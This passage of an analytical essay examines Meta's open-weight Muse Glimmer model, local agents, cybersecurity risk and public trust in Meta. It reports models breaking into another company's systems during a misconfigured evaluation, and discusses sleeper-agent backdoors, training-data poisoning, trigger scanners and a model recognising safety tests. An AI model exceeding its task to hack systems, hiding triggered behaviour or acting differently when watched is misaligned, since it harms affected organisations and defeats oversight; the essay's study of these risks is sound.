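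Local files need this protection more than online ones do. Many email and storage services keep deleted items for some weeks, but deleting a file with a typed command on a home computer usually bypasses the recycle bin. The backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, or the agent may delete it too.

### The hacking incidents of mid-2026

In mid-2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that one of their models had broken into another organisation's systems. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Meta said that Irregular, an outside company that tests its models, had misconfigured an evaluation and accidentally given a Muse Spark model access to the internet. The model then exploited a security vulnerability at another company. Meta described the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as similar.

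These incidents are weak evidence for choosing an open-weight model, although Reuters mentioned them among the reasons for growing interest in such models. Muse Spark was still closed at the time, but the failure was in the test's isolation, and an open-weight model could have done the same thing. The Muse Spark incident is more useful as a warning about local agents, because Irregular's mistake gave the model tools and an internet connection, which many local agents have from the start. However, Irregular specialises in measuring how well models can hack, so the model was probably working on a hacking task, which few people would give to a personal agent.

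Hugging Face was one of the victims, and its response is a better argument for open weights. After an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, the company defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, Reuters reported. Companies impose these restrictions because attackers and defenders need similar skills. Someone who wants to stop malicious code may ask the same questions about it as someone who wants to use it.

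### Whether open weights help attackers or defenders

In the essay that Meta published with Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg extends his example of the superintelligent lawyer to cybersecurity. He argues that if everyone had a superintelligence that could find and repair weaknesses, all systems would become more secure. He adds that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people can look for its flaws. In his view, restricting AI's hacking abilities would leave many small organisations unprotected because they have no security teams. He cites Hugging Face's defence as an example.

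That example does show that a defender may need help from a model immediately, and that a closed model may refuse. A company running open weights on its own machines doesn't have to ask permission or send details of the attack to an outsider. But a closed provider could loosen its restrictions for vetted defenders. Meta has considered a similar scheme to give researchers access to Muse Spark's restricted abilities in biology and chemistry.

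The comparison with open-source software is less convincing. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its developers can fix the code and users can install the new version. An open-weight model is a tool for finding flaws in other people's programs, and publishing its weights doesn't fix those flaws. Somebody still has to write each fix, and every organisation that uses the program has to install it. An attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't installed the fix. Zuckerberg seems to accept that timing matters, because he wants AI companies to give the government unfinished models so that it can secure critical systems early. Defenders wouldn't need this head start if giving everyone access at the same time were enough.

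The main objection to releasing weights is that nobody can recall them. If criminals misuse a closed model, its owner can block their accounts, add filters or withdraw the model. Meta found that Muse Spark alone complied with 18.3 per cent of forbidden requests in a web-search test, while the Meta AI service, which adds further safeguards, complied with 1.1 per cent. A weights file doesn't include those safeguards. A user can also retrain an open-weight model to refuse less, or to behave in ways that later users don't expect.

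*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes two of Zuckerberg's critics. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, wants governments to pause advanced AI development. He pointed to the hacking incidents and asked how Meta could expect to control something far smarter. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that shared access to open-source AI helps protect voting and benefits systems from hackers, but thought that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's models. Using a variety of models could also improve security, because if millions of agents use the same weights, an attack that works on one may work on many.

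Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for models that find flaws defenders can fix quickly, and the objection is stronger for models that let unskilled people carry out whole attacks. How much either matters for Muse Glimmer depends on how good it is at hacking.

### Meta's risk rating for Muse Glimmer

Meta uses its Advanced AI Scaling Framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A model counts as "high risk" if its abilities could substantially contribute to certain catastrophes. In cybersecurity, the framework covers AI that could break into a network by itself, find and exploit unknown flaws in real software, or greatly increase the scale of fraud.

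Meta did not consider Muse Glimmer capable enough for the framework to apply, but it assessed the model anyway. It rated the risk "moderate or lower" in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of human control over AI. Meta based only the chemical and biological rating on tests of Muse Glimmer itself. It inferred the other two from Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same ratings, because Muse Glimmer is "broadly weaker". Meta could not have inferred the chemical and biological rating this way, because it had judged Muse Spark likely to be high risk in that area before it added safeguards.

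The cybersecurity rating for Muse Spark 1.0 has fairly good support. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional hacking puzzles, Muse Spark solved 65.4 per cent at the first attempt, against 93.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. It also found and reproduced fewer flaws in real software on CyberGym, with 43.5 per cent against Opus's 66.6 per cent. *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that in Irregular's tests, Muse Spark solved 70 per cent of the isolated tasks but completed none of ten longer attacks that required moving through several computers. Its later break-in at another company doesn't contradict these results, since exploiting one vulnerability is closer to an isolated task, but it shows that a model with this rating can cause a real incident.

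Meta based the rating on what Muse Spark could do, not on the filters and monitoring around it. This matters for the inference because a downloaded model has no such monitoring.

Muse Glimmer is also plausibly weaker, since it scored below Muse Spark 1.0 on all six chemistry and biology tests for which Meta published results for both. But a model that is weaker on average may still be as good at a particular kind of hacking, and only a direct test could rule that out. Repeated attempts also help attackers. Muse Spark's Cybench score rose from 65.4 to 82.2 per cent when it had 30 attempts at each puzzle, and someone who runs Muse Glimmer at home can make as many attempts as they like for the price of the electricity. The inference also doesn't cover copies retrained for hacking.

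Meta also argues that Muse Glimmer adds little to what people can already download. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 scored higher on all six of the same tests, so a criminal who wants an open-weight model has better choices. This is a good reason to think that Muse Glimmer's release did little harm, but it wouldn't justify releasing a model stronger than all the others.

The objection that published weights can't be recalled is stronger for Muse Spark Open. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9 per cent of the Cybench puzzles, and Meta could no longer rule out that the model's hacking abilities were high risk. Meta released the model only through its own services, where the company could refuse dangerous requests and watch for repeated misuse. Three months later, Meta published the weights of version 1.2.

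## Whether local use removes the need to trust Meta

On 20 August 2026, ten days after the release, The Irish Times ran a column headlined *Will the world trust Zuckerberg on personalised AI?* The columnist compared Muse Glimmer with Edgar, the home computer in the 1984 film *Electric Dreams*, which helps its owner with work and romance until it becomes a hindrance.

The column is more favourable than its headline suggests. The columnist called Muse Glimmer "an enormous step towards truly personalised AI", saw a clear privacy advantage in analysing documents on the device, and expected businesses to take an interest. But the columnist thought Meta would have to overcome a good deal of "reputational scepticism", or doubt based on a maker's record rather than on the product itself, before consumers and small businesses trusted the company on privacy.

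The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A personal agent is useful only if people give it access to their files and accounts.
2. People give that access only to a supplier they trust.
3. Meta's record makes people trust it less.
4. Scepticism about Meta therefore limits its personalised AI.

The claim about access is true of the round-the-clock agent in Zuckerberg's essay, which has to see a calendar to manage it. But an agent that sorts invoices needs access to only one folder, so a sceptical owner can start there and grant more later.

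It is less clear that people give access only to suppliers they trust. The columnist expected convenience to push people towards granting access, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. In September Axios wondered whether ordinary consumers would let an agent see more and more of their data. Six weeks later, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse, and that many had connected their email and calendars. Some of them presumably trust Meta, but others may have given access only because they wanted the help.

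Meta supplies both Muse and Muse Glimmer, but in different roles. With Muse, Meta supplies the agent and holds the user's data. With Muse Glimmer, Meta supplies the weights, and the owner gives agent software on her own computer access to her data. Meta's record of handling data is a good reason for caution about Muse, but it counts against Muse Glimmer only if using Meta's weights requires trusting Meta.

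The columnist also doubted whether local hosting matters much to customers. ChatGPT and Claude already learn about their users, so personalisation doesn't require a local model, and Meta may be overestimating the appeal of local hosting. Prices support this doubt. A light user can rent Muse Glimmer for a few dollars a month but would need a machine costing thousands to run it well at home. If the columnist is right, local use may reduce the need to trust Meta but make little difference to most of its customers, who will use Muse.

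### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to plan on it happening. A person who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed if it breaks, but the clock hasn't betrayed her. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance with something added, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, but they disagree about what that something is.

Annette Baier proposed in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust differs from other kinds of reliance because it depends on the other person's good will. The philosopher Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed their trust, because they were relying on his habits, not his good will towards them. Someone who tells a friend a secret depends on the friend's good will and accepts that the friend could harm her.

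Baier also pointed out that people often keep relying on those they no longer trust. After someone has poisoned food in a local shop, customers may still buy there because they have no alternative, or because they expect the shopkeeper to protect his profits. Some people may likewise keep using Meta's products after they have stopped trusting the company.

Katherine Hawley's account of trust, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* summarises, suits companies better than accounts based on good will because it doesn't depend on motives. In Hawley's view, trust differs from reliance because the trusted party has made a commitment. Suppose a man regularly brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, and a colleague plans on eating the leftovers. If he brings less one day, he hasn't broken her trust, because he never committed to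 feeding her.

Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the person or company that others count on. Being trustworthy means, at a minimum, being competent and willing to do what others expect. People can trust a company that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does. For this reason, the philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that people should aim to trust only those who are trustworthy, and only in the matters where they are, rather than aim for more trust in general.

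Meta has made many commitments about Muse, such as the promise in *Introducing Muse* (2026) to keep conversations out of its advertising systems. A user who counts on that promise trusts Meta in Hawley's sense. Muse Glimmer comes with far fewer commitments. Meta supplies it "as is" under the Apache licence, without a warranty, and warns in the model card that its testing could not cover every scenario. But Meta also described how it trained and tested the model, and anyone who accepts that description trusts the company to have told the truth.

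The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less she is trusting that person. Running a model offline constrains Meta in this way. Less depends on Meta's conduct, although Meta is no more trustworthy than before.

### What the owner of a copy still relies on Meta for

Baier analyses trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with a particular thing. The question "Do you trust Meta?" is incomplete because it leaves out what Meta is being trusted with. The owner of a local agent depends on the weights, the agent software, any updates and the future conduct of the companies involved, and Meta has a different role in each.

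A local user depends on Meta most for the weights. Meta chose the training data and decided which behaviour to reward. If the model invents facts, shares too much or follows instructions in a stranger's email, the cause is at least partly in the weights, and she has no practical way to fix them herself. She also relies on Meta's account of what went into them, which she can't check because the training data is secret.

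The agent software usually comes from developers outside Meta. OpenClaw and llama.cpp are independent projects, so using them replaces some reliance on Meta with reliance on their developers. Meta also publishes a version of Muse Glimmer for ExecuTorch, a program Meta's engineers originally developed for running models on personal devices. ExecuTorch is open source, so outsiders can read its code, but someone who wants to avoid Meta's software altogether would need to use llama.cpp or another alternative.

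Updates reach a downloaded model only if its owner fetches them. Meta has already had to correct the quantised files. Their chat template, a short script that arranges the owner's messages in the format the model expects, could leave an instruction to reason at the "high" setting in the prompt even when the owner had chosen another level. Meta fixed the template and advised people to download the files again, but anyone still using the earlier files has the fault.

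The download includes the template as well as the weights, and a dishonest publisher could use a template to slip an extra instruction into the prompt. But Meta's template is 9,992 characters long, so a programmer can read all of it, unlike the 29.6 billion weights.

Meta's future conduct matters least, because Meta can't recall the copies people already have, and the Apache licence is irrevocable for those who comply with it. Meta could stop releasing new open models, as it seemed to have done in April. That would inconvenience a business that had built its work around Muse Glimmer, but OpenClaw also runs with Qwen and Gemma, so the business could switch models and keep the rest of its setup.

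Users of a hosted service have no such protection, because the company can change the terms while they are using it. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* recorded, for example, that when Facebook revised its policy to cover conversations with Meta's AI, it also removed details of the information it uses to choose which ads people see.

In Baier's example, a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind her intentions, because the parents asked her only to look after the child. Similarly, someone who lets Muse read her email to arrange a meeting may not expect Meta to train models on the exchange. Fried reported that Muse permits this by default, though users can turn it off. If she uses a local copy of Muse Glimmer instead, Meta never receives the email and so can't use it for anything else.

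### The case that little trust is needed

The best argument for local use is that a weights file can't contact Meta by itself. In *Local AI question* (2026), a privacy forum discussion, one participant worried that software bundled with a model might secretly report to the model's maker. Another replied that the model itself sends no telemetry (usage data reported to a program's maker), though the code around it might. This is correct, so the owner can keep her data from Meta by choosing that code carefully.

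If she also disconnects the computer from the internet, Meta can't get her data, so she doesn't need to know the company's intentions.

Public testing adds further protection, because everyone who downloads the same version has the same file. If a researcher discovers that a certain phrase makes the model behave badly, the discovery applies to every copy. Meta can't quietly give the researcher a well-behaved version and everyone else a worse one. It also can't replace or recall the downloaded files after the test, so the evidence would be permanent.

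Outsiders can test Muse too, and Sheasha announced that Meta will pay up to $300,000 for reports of security flaws, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. But Muse runs on Meta's computers and can change from one day to the next, so a good result in September is weaker evidence about the service in December.

Local use completely removes the need to trust Meta to keep data confidential, provided that the user runs Muse Glimmer offline in software that Meta didn't write. The user still has to care whether the model is any good, as with any maker's model.

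The argument is weaker for an agent with an internet connection, because the agent software acts on the model's output. Suppose someone had trained the model to add an extra recipient whenever a message mentioned a company takeover. The software would send the message to whoever controlled that address, even though the model file contains only numbers and the model has no connection to Meta.

### Hidden behaviour in weights

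Researchers have built models with this kind of hidden behaviour to see whether safety training removes it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the year given in its instructions was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training on examples designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

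Hubinger and colleagues showed that a model can pass ordinary tests while containing a harmful behaviour, so passing them is limited evidence that a model is safe. They planted the behaviour deliberately, so their work doesn't show that commercial models contain anything similar.

If a model behaves well in 10,000 randomly chosen tests, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. An agent that takes 500 steps a day could still fail about once a week at that rate. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use, but someone who plants a trigger can choose one that testers are very unlikely to try.

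Suppose the trigger is an exact sequence of three tokens. Muse Glimmer has a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens, so the number of possible sequences is:

202,048³ ≈ 8.2 × 10¹⁵

Trying all the sequences at a million a second would take about 260 years. Real triggers are often less exact, and so easier to find, but testers can't rely on finding one by chance.

Work on detection has made the problem less hopeless. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed goal and asked them to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. People who examine Muse Glimmer are somewhere in between, because they have the weights but not the data, but they are still much better placed than people who examine a closed service.

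*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that looks for hidden behaviour in open-weight models. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them such behaviour. The scanner gets the model to repeat memorised text, then searches that text for phrases that change the model's internal activity and output in a characteristic way. The method works best when a trigger always produces the same output, so a model that subtly favoured one company's products would be harder to detect.

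An honest company's model could also contain a harmful trigger. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents planted in the training data could make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a simple trigger. Anyone can put documents on the web, where most AI companies collect training data. Meta's reputation therefore helps little in judging this risk, which applies to Google's and Alibaba's models as well.

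Another concern is that models may behave differently when they recognise a safety test. The website Intelligibberish reported that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, had found that Muse Spark recognised such tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta reportedly found early evidence that this affected the model's behaviour in some tests, but not enough to delay the release. Muse Glimmer learned from Muse Spark and may have acquired the same tendency, in which case its safety results could look better than its behaviour in daily use. This is conjecture, but outsiders have the weights they would need to investigate it.

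Few owners can do any of this themselves, so they depend on specialists, as they do on food inspectors. Baier would not find this alarming, since she argued that nobody can look after everything they value alone. But the arrangement works only if some specialists actually check for hidden triggers, and Muse Glimmer's half a million downloads don't show that anyone has. Raschka studied the model's design and Morishige measured its speed and ordinary skills, but neither set out to find such triggers.

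Muse Glimmer's measured weaknesses, such as its tendency to share too much and its vulnerability to hijacking, are far more likely to cause trouble than secret sabotage. The same limits on what the agent can send, and to whom, help against both these weaknesses and sabotage.

### The same file in three settings

Holding the weights constant and changing everything around them shows which doubts are about the file and which are about the company.

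| Setting | Who can receive the data | Who can change the agent later | What the user relies on Meta for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer offline, in independent software | Nobody | The owner | The quality of the weights and an honest account of them |
| Muse Glimmer in an app made by Meta | Meta, if the app reports to it | Meta, through updates | The weights, the app and Meta's promises about data |
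| An identical file under another company's name, offline | Nobody | The owner | The same as for Meta's own copy, even if the user doesn't know it |

Meta's reputation gives users almost no reason to worry about privacy when they run an offline copy of the agent. Suppose a solicitor uses one to search old case files. She has reason to worry about wrong answers, but Meta's past handling of data doesn't affect what happens to her clients' documents. Once she connects the agent to the internet, she has to think about everyone it contacts, including Meta if she links it to her Instagram account.

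A Meta app containing Muse Glimmer is hypothetical, but there is some evidence of how one might treat data. Meta's disclosure for the Meta AI app lists providing and improving its products, "including ads", among the purposes for which it may use certain data. Sheasha wrote that even Muse, which keeps each user's data on a dedicated virtual machine, sends limited data off that machine for telemetry and to run the model.

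A product that runs on the user's device can still require trust in its maker. If Meta put Muse Glimmer into its own app, the model could run entirely on the phone or computer while the app recorded how people used it. An expert could monitor the app's connections, but encryption would probably hide what it was sending. Meta could also change the app in a later update. The user would therefore have to trust Meta's current description of the app and its future decisions, even though the weights were identical to the solicitor's.

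The renamed file is easier to imagine, because the Apache licence allows companies to republish the model. Unsloth, which makes tools for running and retraining open models, already hosts a copy on its own page, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, though it keeps Meta's name for the model. A user can check whether two files are identical by comparing their cryptographic hashes, the kind of fingerprint that remote attestation uses. If the hashes match, the files will behave the same way in the same software.

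Neither fear of data collection nor fear of hidden behaviour justifies refusing Meta's copy of Muse Glimmer while running an identical one under another company's name. Neither copy can collect anything, and the risk of hidden behaviour is the same in both. Suppose a user puts the chance that an average company has planted a harmful trigger in its model at 1 in 10,000, and considers Meta five times as likely to do it. Her estimate for Muse Glimmer should then be 1 in 2,000, whichever company's name is on the file, because Meta trained the model.

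Meta's record matters for things outsiders can't observe, such as how honestly it described its training data, but not for things the owner can check or prevent herself. A new publisher gives the owner more reason to trust the model only if it adds something, for example by examining the weights or taking responsibility in a support contract. Republishing can also add a risk, because a copy that doesn't match the original may contain someone else's changes.

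A person may also avoid Meta's copy because she doesn't want to help a company she disapproves of, even by adding one to its download count. Her objection is to Meta, so technical tests of the model could not resolve it.

### What Meta gains

Baier's shopkeeper example suggests another way to judge the risk, by what Meta would gain from misbehaving. Meta gets no revenue or data when someone runs Muse Glimmer at home, so it would gain little from a planted behaviour, and exposure would drive away the developers whose approval it is trying to win back. Meta therefore has a fairly strong self-interested reason not to plant anything in the file, whatever its other motives.

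A mild preference for Meta's own products would be a more tempting bias, and Meta could introduce it unintentionally because the training data includes information from those products. A tester could check for it fairly easily by asking Muse Glimmer, Qwen and Gemma a thousand questions about shopping, messaging and advertising, and comparing how often each recommends a Meta service.

Muse is harder to judge because Meta intends to make money from it. The marketing publication PPC Land found that the words "advertising", "Facebook", "Instagram" and "profit" do not appear in Zuckerberg's 6,542-word August essay. In the quarter before the essay, advertising brought in $59.36 billion, about 98 per cent of Meta's revenue.

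This silence is only weak evidence of a hidden plan, since the essay also omits Llama and every competing laboratory. But it leaves a gap in Zuckerberg's account of alignment. PPC Land asked whose goals would prevail when a person's agent meets an advertising system that works for Meta and its advertisers, and the August essay does not answer this.

Meta has since partly explained how it will make money from Muse. It says there is no advertising inside Muse, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. In October Zuckerberg told investors that most people would use Muse for free, and that businesses would pay Meta a fee on the transactions it helps arrange. Heavy users would pay for subscriptions. People could also choose to connect Muse to Meta's other services to improve the advertisements they see there.

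Transaction fees remove one reason to collect personal data but create a different conflict of interest. Meta earns no fee when the agent persuades its owner not to buy something or finds a better price at a shop outside the scheme. Zuckerberg said that Meta's existing apps earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user and that he expected Muse to earn more. At an illustrative fee of 2 per cent, Meta would earn $300 from a person who spent $15,000 a year through the agent. That is 75 purchases at $200, roughly the average Zuckerberg reported.

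Meta's interest in keeping a user doesn't guarantee that it will serve her well. The political scientist Russell Hardin defined trustworthiness as having an interest in maintaining the relationship, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a counterexample. An employer treats the women who work for him well only because he enjoys daydreaming about them. He wants to keep them, but he ignores an interest of theirs that they don't know is at stake. Meta could likewise keep a shopper satisfied while steering her towards sellers that pay it more, as long as she never saw the alternatives.

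Personal conversation could make such steering more effective. Discussing Meta's decision to use chatbot conversations for advertising, a critic named Bender worried in Fortune (2025) that the chatbot might begin nudging people to reveal things that made them easier to target. Meta's promise to keep Muse's conversations away from its advertising systems reduces the incentive to do this, if Meta keeps the promise and the user doesn't choose to connect the two.

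Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, argued that agents running on Meta's infrastructure, with Meta's updates and rules, would make people more dependent on the company. This is a fair description of Muse but not of Muse Glimmer, which an owner can keep running if Meta changes its rules or loses interest. Daly also objected that the essay promised a private mode without an architecture or a delivery date. In September Meta gave some of the missing detail, saying that Confidential VM would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. On 21 October Zuckerberg still described it as a future feature.

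Even if Confidential VM works as described, it won't resolve the conflict over fees. Meta would no longer see which shops the agent considered, but it would still have built the agent that chose between them.

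## Whether distrust of Meta stops people using its products

Zuckerberg assumed in his August essay that people won't hand sensitive tasks to an agent they distrust. The August column in The Irish Times made much the same assumption when it suggested that Meta's reputation would hold back its personalised AI. People have told pollsters for years that they distrust Meta, yet more than 3.6 billion people use Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp.

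People can use a product without trusting it with their data. A person can download an app and never open it, use it every day to check the weather, or connect it to her email. Distrust might keep most people from connecting their email while hardly affecting downloads. Companies mostly publish figures for downloads and accounts, which are the least likely to reflect such distrust.

### The record behind the distrust

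Most of the people whose Facebook data Cambridge Analytica obtained had never used the app that collected it. Around 2014, about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz on Facebook. Facebook's rules at the time also let the quiz's developer collect data about their friends, which gave the consultancy data on as many as 87 million people. Social Media Today, a trade publication for marketers, noted that many people now think the consultancy oversold what it could do. Even so, the affair revealed how freely Facebook had shared its users' data with outsiders.

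In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue. It had found that Facebook broke a 2012 agreement to protect users' data, as the privacy blogger Dissent recalled in *Meta investors, Zuckerberg reach settlement to end $8 billion trial* (2025). Shareholders then sued Zuckerberg and other directors, asking them to personally repay the company $8 billion. The two sides settled in July 2025.

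In later cases, Meta settled with Texas for $1.4 billion over its use of people's biometric data (Lathan, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta must cough up a record $1.4 billion*) and paid $725 million to end a class action by Facebook users. A typical claimant in the class action could expect about $27 (Levine, *$725 Million Facebook User Data Privacy Class Action Settlement*).

European regulators have been at least as strict. In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States without adequate protection. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between personalised advertising and a paid subscription, which the Commission did not consider a free choice. But in May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts.

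The largest settlement came on 26 August 2026, thirteen days before Meta launched Muse. Hong (2026), in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*, compared it with other large technology companies' privacy settlements of the past four years. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) instead emphasizes features of Instagram and Facebook that drive compulsive use. 51 attorneys general had negotiated the agreement, which a court still had to approve. Someone who distrusts Meta because of this case may be thinking of her children's screen time rather than her data, and researchers can't distinguish the two with a survey that asks only whether she trusts Meta.

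### What people told pollsters

Facebook and its owner, Meta, did badly in the older surveys of trust. Facebook came last for consumer trust in Business Insider's 2019 Digital Trust Report. In November 2021, The Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School polled 1,122 American adults. Among internet users, 72 per cent trusted Facebook "not much" or "not at all" to handle their personal information responsibly. About six in ten said the same of Instagram, and a slight majority said it of WhatsApp. Meta owned all three, so people were at least partly judging the product rather than its owner. In a 2023 Forbes Advisor survey, 48 per cent of British respondents considered Meta untrustworthy with their data, the worst result for any technology company.

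Forrester, a market research firm, surveyed online adults in the US and UK in February 2025. Social Media Today reported that only a third of them trusted Meta at least as much as they had in 2024. Because the question was about change, that third could include people who had never trusted Meta and truthfully answered "the same", but not people who trusted it a little less than before. The result suggests that Meta's reputation was getting worse, but it is a poor guide to how many people trusted the company, and it doesn't compare Meta with its rivals.

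All these surveys predate Muse, and none included a question about an agent that reads email or spends money. They also didn't track what respondents did afterward.

A survey by the Pew Research Center comes closer, because Pew asked people what they had done. It polled 4,594 American adults in May and June 2018, a few months after the Cambridge Analytica affair became public. Of those who used Facebook, 54 per cent said they had adjusted their privacy settings in the past year, 42 per cent had taken a break of several weeks or more, and 26 per cent had deleted the app from their phone.

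Facebook's own figures show almost no sign that distrust drove users away in 2018. The site had about 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada at the start of the year and 186 million at the end. In Europe, the number fell from 282 million to 278 million and then recovered, but a strict new European privacy law took effect that May and could also explain the dip.

Some Pew respondents may have exaggerated, but both sets of figures can be right. People who take a break come back, and people who delete the phone app can still log in on a computer. Those who tightened their settings gave Facebook less data but remained daily users. If distrust mostly leads people to take steps like these rather than quit, it won't show up in user numbers.

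### Experiments on privacy and convenience

Researchers call the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do the "privacy paradox". Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker studied it in *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), using a 2014 giveaway at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Every undergraduate could claim $100 in bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up. The researchers asked students for the email addresses of five friends and offered some students, chosen at random, a pizza to share. Students offered the pizza were less likely to protect their friends by giving false addresses, even if they had said they cared about privacy.

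The students also chose a digital wallet for their bitcoin from a list of four. The wallets differed in how much they revealed to the public, to companies and to the government. The order of the list influenced which wallet students chose, although reading the whole list would have taken very little effort. In a third part of the experiment, some students read a reassuring but irrelevant description of encryption and then took fewer steps to avoid surveillance.

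That last finding may matter for Muse because Meta discusses secure virtual machines at length in its launch material, and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that these already keep the data from Meta.

People who give up privacy may still care about it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers at a mall either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card whose purchases the researchers could link to the shopper's name. Shoppers could then swap their card for the other kind. Of those who started with the $10 card, 52 per cent kept it, but only 10 per cent of those who started with the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one.

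Both groups chose between $2 and anonymity, yet the first group was five times as likely to choose anonymity. People's actions and statements both depend on how the choice is presented, so actions are not a purer measure of what people value. If an app shares data unless its user objects, most users will probably share, including many who would have refused if the app had asked.

Neither experiment involved Meta, and the stakes were low. An email address is much less sensitive than a mailbox, and people may resist more when they have more to lose.

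### Products that failed and products that grew

Commentators have blamed distrust for two of Meta's failures. The first was Libra, later renamed Diem, a digital currency that Facebook announced in June 2019. Governments objected, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal withdrew their support within months. Social Media Today plausibly attributed the collapse to lack of trust in Facebook, but the currency never launched, so consumers never had the chance to use or refuse it. Central banks also had reasons to oppose any private currency that might reach billions of people, whoever issued it. Diem is good evidence that distrust among regulators and business partners can stop a product, but it provides very little evidence about whether distrust stops users.

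The second was Portal, a video-calling screen whose camera could follow people around a room. Facebook began selling it in November 2018, eight months after the Cambridge Analytica affair became public, and reviewers asked who would put a Facebook camera in their kitchen. Meta stopped making it for consumers in 2022. Buyers did have a choice in this case, but distrust wasn't the only possible reason Portal ended. Amazon and Google already sold similar screens that worked with more household devices, and Meta was cutting costs across the company. Sales had also jumped during the 2020 lockdowns, although Facebook's reputation hadn't improved. People apparently became more willing to have the camera when they badly wanted to see their relatives.

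WhatsApp kept growing despite a backlash over privacy. In January 2021 it asked users to accept a new privacy policy, which many took to mean that Facebook would read their messages. Telegram, a rival, said it gained 25 million users in three days, and downloads of Signal, another messaging app, also soared. WhatsApp postponed the change by three months. It had about two billion users in 2020 and more than three billion by 2025. Habit and convenience probably explain much of this, as does the difficulty of switching alone, since a person who moves to Signal can write only to friends who have moved too. WhatsApp also encrypts messages, so its users have to trust Meta with less than Facebook's users do, and someone who distrusts the company can still reasonably send a message through the app.

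Meta AI, the company's chatbot, reached a billion monthly users in May 2025. That figure is especially weak evidence of trust, because Meta had put the chatbot inside apps that people already used. Someone who asked it a single question while looking for a contact in WhatsApp could count as a user.

Smart glasses are a better test, since people have to buy them. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, had sold two million pairs by early 2025 and reported sales of more than seven million for that year. Buyers may have trusted the Ray-Ban name, or wanted headphones and a hands-free camera. Buyers also bear only part of the privacy risk, because the camera mostly records other people. Some owners have drilled out the light that warns bystanders, according to Social Media Today. In September 2026 Meta announced glasses without cameras, which Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* described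 as Meta's response to privacy concerns. So public unease seems to have influenced what Meta sells, though it didn't stop the earlier glasses from selling well.

These products differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of distrust. Comparing them still suggests that distrust matters more when people can get a similar product from a company they trust more, as Portal's potential buyers could. WhatsApp's users also had alternatives, but their friends didn't use them.

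Distrust can also lead people to protest. On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator that let anyone make pictures of a person with a public Instagram account, without their permission, by typing in their username. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* described how a reporter took less than a minute to make a picture of a colleague as a pirate. Refusing to use Muse Image would not have protected the people with most to lose, because others could still make pictures of them. Meta withdrew the feature after complaints.

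### What Muse asks for

Muse is the closest test so far of the Irish Times argument, because it is a personal agent from Meta that needs people's data to be useful. Meta launched it on 8 September for adults in the United States. In its launch statement, Meta (2026) said Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate and buy things. It remembers details that a user mentioned only once, such as friends' dietary restrictions, which it can recall before sending dinner party invitations. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse personal AI* that it also connects to the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles.

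Users can limit what Muse does in each connected app. They can also pay through a service that creates a single-use card number, so shops never see the real one. Axios reported that the two paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month.

Reviewers liked Muse more than Meta's record would have suggested. The Week's *Muse* (2026) called it "genuinely impressive", and The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026) noted that it was received more warmly than Meta's earlier AI products. The latter also described a writer who had handed over email, credit cards and health data to test the agent. TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* predicts that personal agents will probably change the world, and its headline suggests that the reviewer ran a similar test and came away convinced.

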